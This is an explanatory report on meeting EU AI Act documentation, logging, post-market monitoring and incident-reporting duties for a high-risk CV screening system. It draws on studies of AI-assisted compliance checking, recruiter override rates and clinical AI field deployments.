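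The researchers used DoXpert to help fill the gaps, which roughly doubled the length of both documents, and gave the results to the three legal experts. DoXpert's answers matched the majority of the experts' on 97% of the questions for the credit system and 85% for the medical one, but a tool that always answered "yes" would have scored 94% and 82%. The experts still found 16 items missing or inadequate across the two documents, and DoXpert flagged only five of them. Because DoXpert had guided the revision, most of the remaining problems were bound to be ones it couldn't detect. A provider should check the final draft with a different tool from the one it used to improve it.

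People still had to decide how much detail was enough and catch misreadings. DoXpert, for example, counted general fairness metrics as information on accuracy for particular groups, and it missed relevant passages that used different words from the question. Covering the final Act would require adding six questions to the 65, including one on the user interface.

The models in the study date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a provider could achieve now. More recent work covers related tasks. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* presents a tool that uses a system's documentation to identify which requirements apply to it, and tries the tool on two open-source systems. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a competition in answering questions about the Act, such as whether the technical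 documentation must specify the required hardware. The competition's baseline combined GPT-5.5 with a search of the official text. Answering such questions correctly requires knowledge of the law, but checking a file also requires judging whether the evidence in it is good enough.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) comes closer to that task. It tests whether language models reach the same judgement as legal experts about excerpts from technical documentation. A language model wrote the excerpts about fictional AI systems. It was instructed to describe "a coherent and realistic set of technical and operational facts", with numbers that were consistent with each other.

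### Files that are complete only on paper

If a language model can write convincing documentation for an imaginary system, it can write equally convincing documentation for tests a provider never ran. This can happen without any intent to deceive. An engineer who asks a chatbot to "complete the section on human oversight" may get three fluent paragraphs about trained reviewers and regular audits, and file them without checking that the reviewers are trained or the audits take place.

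The study by Sovrano and colleagues shows how easily this could occur. DoXpert reported that the credit system's draft contained no assessment of human oversight. The researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and DoXpert then answered "yes". This was reasonable in an experiment on documents, since the system was a prototype that no bank used. At a real provider, the same steps would make the entry look complete while the safeguard was still missing from the system. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because it couldn't tell from the text alone whether the reviewers described there exist.

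Checklists can have the same effect without any AI. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They warned that teams may misuse checklists that don't fit their work. If a compliance officer rewards completed boxes, teams may tick them without doing the checks.

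The best protection is to link each claim to records outside the file. The entry on unread CVs should link to the test plan, the anonymised answers of the 59 recruiters and the version of the screen they saw. Someone who didn't write the file can then pick entries at random and trace them to their records. If 8 of 80 entries have no supporting records, a person who checks 20 at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Finding one is reason enough to check the rest.

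Drafting tools are safer if they can only arrange existing records and must leave a visible gap where a record is missing. The provider also has to accept that a file with honest gaps will look less finished than one filled with invented content. Stating that no screen reader user took part in the test makes the entry look weaker to anyone who counts gaps, but it lets the provider see what to test next and the authority see where applicants may still be at risk.

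## Logs, field studies and monitoring after release

The AI Act requires the provider and the deployer to keep collecting evidence while the screener is in use, because conditions change after release. The recruiters who tested it knew they were being watched, which is no longer the case once it is on sale. Employers also use it for new vacancies, and the provider updates the model.

### Duties after release

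Article 12, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match. The screener's provider has to work out which events are relevant.

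Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically", so the provider cannot just wait for customers to complain. The data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets Articles 9 to 15. These include human oversight, so accuracy figures alone are not enough. The provider describes its monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text provided for a binding template for this plan. According to the Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties apply to the screener.

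The employer must monitor the screener according to the instructions and tell applicants that it is using the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the Act, deployers "may" supply data for the provider's monitoring, but the provider has no general right to their logs. A provider with 40 customers should therefore write into each contract which figures it will receive every month.

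Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply, because the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III and these articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives a start date of 2 August 2026 for AI in many regulated products. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives later dates for incident reporting, with 2 August 2028 for such products and 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The later dates seem more plausible, because the rule that makes a system high-risk was also postponed.

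### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. It can send an incomplete report first.

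The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the part on fundamental rights as covering only breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. The harm can also be indirect, as when an employer looks only at the applications the AI has let through.

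In the uneven case, the screener wrongly rejects 25 of the 40 suitable applicants with a career break each month, most of them women. It does not exclude women as such, so a lawyer would have to judge whether this is unlawful discrimination. If it is, and the same fault affects applicants in three member states at once, it could count as a "widespread infringement". The provider must report such an infringement within two days, which leaves no time to start looking for data.

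The draft guidance excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors". A provider would have a weak defence if it argued that the recruiters should have caught the wrong rejections, because Article 14 itself names over-reliance as a possible tendency. The provider must also investigate without first altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission counts changes to log files as such alterations, so an engineer who hurriedly retrains the model and clears the old logs could cause a second breach.

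### What the draft logging standards cover

The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. Its table of contents follows the purposes in Article 12, with separate headings for events that point to a hazard, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events used for monitoring by the provider or deployer. Other headings cover storage, retention, privacy and the "continual reassessment" of which events to log.

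The draft refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), for AI system logging in general. Under the international draft, a log entry can contain a time, source, event type, data and severity level. Its example events include a user override, and it has a category for events triggered by human oversight. It also requires providers to justify in the technical documentation how they chose the events to log.

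ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a good reason to start with the questions people will want to answer using the logs. An engineer working on a hiring system who starts with what is easy to record will probably log every server error but not whether the recruiter opened the CV.

### What a log needs to show about oversight

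To show how oversight is going, the screener's log has to answer four questions about each application.

| Question | What to record | What the record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What did the recruiter see? | The recommendation, any flag, the order in which they appeared, and the versions of the model and screen | Whether the recruiter noticed the flag |
| How long did they look? | When the CV was open and when the recruiter was active | Whether they were reading, or had read a printed copy |
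| What did they do? | The provisional view, the final decision, any undo or request for help | Advice from a colleague across the desk |
| Why? | A reason from a short list, with an optional comment | Whether this was the real reason |

The log must link the entries for each application, because a provisional "invite" followed by a final "reject" means something different from two rejections. It must record both what the model calculated and what was on the screen. If a fault hides all flags for a week, the model's records will still show that it produced them.

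Logs need to record more than whether the recruiter accepted the recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinicians' overrides, cites a study of intensive care staff who received AI advice on sepsis. They responded in four ways: they ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it. A simple log will record "accepted" both for someone who relies on a recommendation and for someone who considers it and agrees.

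### When the override rate falls from 8% to 1%

Suppose a recruiter handles 500 applications a month and overrides 40 of the system's recommendations, or 8%. Six months later, the recruiter overrides five, or 1%. The table shows how this drop could happen because the system improved or because the recruiter stopped checking its recommendations.

| | At first | Better system | Recruiter has stopped checking |
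|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 25 | 2 | 4 |
| Override rate | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions | 35 | 4 | 28 |

A more accurate model alone could not cause this fall in the override rate. At first, the recruiter overrides 25 of 475 correct recommendations, or 5.3%. If the recruiter kept overriding correct recommendations at that rate, the overall override rate would stay above 5% even with a perfect model. The "better system" must therefore also have helped the recruiter recognise correct recommendations, for instance by showing the relevant passages of the CV.

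The number of wrong decisions falls in both cases. It falls even for the recruiter who has stopped checking and lets 24 of 25 wrong recommendations through, because that recruiter also makes fewer unnecessary overrides. The drop in the hit rate from 60% to 4% reveals the problem, but the hit rate can't be calculated from the log because nobody has recorded which recommendations were wrong.

The provider and employer can test some explanations with data they already have. If the rate fell for all four recruiters in the week of an update, the update is the likely cause. If it fell gradually for one recruiter while the others stayed at 8%, the cause is probably that person or their workload. The provider can also run the old and new models on the same set of CVs to see whether the error rate has fallen.

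Provisional views can also help identify recruiters who aren't reading. About 80% of the recommendations are "reject", so a recruiter who enters "reject" every time will match those and then switch to "invite" for the other 20%. A long run of identical provisional views followed by many switches is therefore a warning sign. Shorter reading times are more ambiguous, because a clearer screen also saves time.

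The best evidence of whether the system is better or the recruiter has stopped checking comes from having a colleague reread a sample. Of the 495 recommendations that the recruiter accepted, two would be wrong in the first case and 24 in the second. A colleague who carefully rereads 100 of them, chosen at random, has a 4% chance of finding at least two wrong ones in the first case and a 97% chance in the second. This takes about 13 hours, so it makes sense only when there is a reason for it in the log.

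Other factors may also explain override rates. *Learning from Disagreement* cites research in which workload, repeated exposure to alerts and interface design affected how clinicians responded. *SimClinician* (2025), which presents a simulated test environment for psychologists working with AI, reports that the wording of advice also affects override rates. Changing the label from "probably unsuitable" to "reject" could therefore lower the rate even if the model and the recruiter's diligence stayed the same.

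The provider should determine the cause before it uses overrides to train the next model. Otherwise, 24 wrong recommendations a month that a recruiter accepted without checking could enter the training data as approved. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes this kind of training with clinicians' overrides.

### Two field studies in clinics

Logs can also fail to record the problem at all. An early and well-known example comes from fieldwork that Urquhart and colleagues cite. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's system to screen photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy.

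Before the system arrived, nurses emailed photographs to an eye specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and typically waited another one to two weeks for the results. The AI could give a result during the visit, but MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that it rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to assess. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. They told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurses saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

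A separate accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Both results can be true, because even an accurate system can make patients miss a day's work. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, says 8% to 39% of images in Thai screening were rejected, which is a good reason to report rejection rates for each site.

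Beede and colleagues could have counted the rejected images from the system's log, but they had to visit the clinics to see the lighting and hear about patients' journeys. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't determine how many patients were worse off. Several of them worked for Google, which gave them good access but also an interest in the outcome. The study is still a useful model for Article 72 because a developer examined its own product in use. For a CV screening system, the equivalent of a rejected image is a CV that the system can't read, and a visit might reveal that recruiters leave those CVs until last.

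A more recent study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), combined logs with a comparison group. It examined AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and marks possible errors green, yellow or red. The tool used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI tested it with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool over almost 40,000 visits.

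Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among clinicians without it, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. This suggests that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before it flagged them. The researchers also recorded the colour of the final assessment, which shows whether clinicians responded to a warning.

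Physicians independently graded a sample of visits to check whether clinicians had just learned to write notes that satisfied the AI. The AI's colours corresponded to the physicians' ratings of severity. In this study the AI checked people, so its results don't apply to recruiters, who check the screener. But an employer that finds fewer overrides could use the same method, comparing recruiters on the old and new screens and having someone independent grade a sample of their decisions.

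### Interviews, complaints and the return to the risk table

When a log shows something odd, asking the user is often the quickest way to find out why. A recruiter whose log shows no opened CVs may be printing them all, or may be skipping them because a manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday. As before release, the provider should ask about particular days and applications and spend a few hours watching the work.

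Providers can also learn from rejected applicants' complaints. Suppose recruiters follow every recommendation, and 2% of the 1,600 applicants with a "reject" recommendation complain each month. Of those 32 complaints, one on average would come from a wrongly rejected applicant. Rereading rejected applications at random would find errors at the same rate, so the provider learns little from the number of complaints and more from their content. If three applicants to different employers report that the upload form cut off their CV, the provider discovers a fault that would otherwise have looked like three weak applications.

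The provider should add each confirmed finding to the table of use errors it drew up before release. For "Block rejection on Fridays", it can now replace the analyst's rating of "occasional" with a measured rate. If the log shows this error in 15% of weeks at one employer and never at the others, the provider should first ask what is different there. It should add a row for each new cause, with a countermeasure and a test. It may also have to change the instructions or start logging something else, such as whether a recruiter exported the list.

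### Logs as surveillance of recruiters

A log that shows how long each recruiter spent on each CV is also a record of their performance. An employer could use it to rank recruiters by speed or justify a dismissal. Recruiters would be right to object, and the provider should take the objection seriously too, because recruiters who know that their manager counts reading time will leave CVs open while they do something else, and the log will stop being evidence of oversight.

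The AI Act gives recruiters some protection. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the workers who will be subject to it and their representatives. Annex III also lists AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so an employer that fed the logs into such a tool would take on a second set of duties.

The GDPR still applies, so the employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for the logs. It may collect only what that purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary. Recruiters' consent is a poor basis, because few employees feel free to refuse. Member states can set more specific rules for employment. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Article 12's logging requirement does not entitle an employer to use the logs for appraisals.

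Good design can reduce the problem. The screener could record reading time in broad bands, such as under 30 seconds, for only two weeks each quarter. It doesn't have to record keystrokes, webcam images or eye movements. The log can replace names with codes, and someone outside the recruiters' line of management can hold the key. The provider needs only totals for each version and customer. A written agreement can rule out using the data for pay or discipline, and recruiters should be able to see their own records. Logs of remote biometric identification can't be completely anonymous, because they must identify the people who verified a match.

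Showing the employer only the team's total protects recruiters' privacy, but it can hide a change in one person's behaviour. If one of four recruiters falls from 8% to 1% while the others stay at 8%, the team's rate drops only to 6.25%. Individual trends labelled with codes instead of names would show the change without revealing whose it is. The compliance officer could then have a sample of that person's decisions reread, and ask for the name only if the sample contained too many errors. Since the cause may well be the workload, the first conversation should be about how much time the recruiter has.
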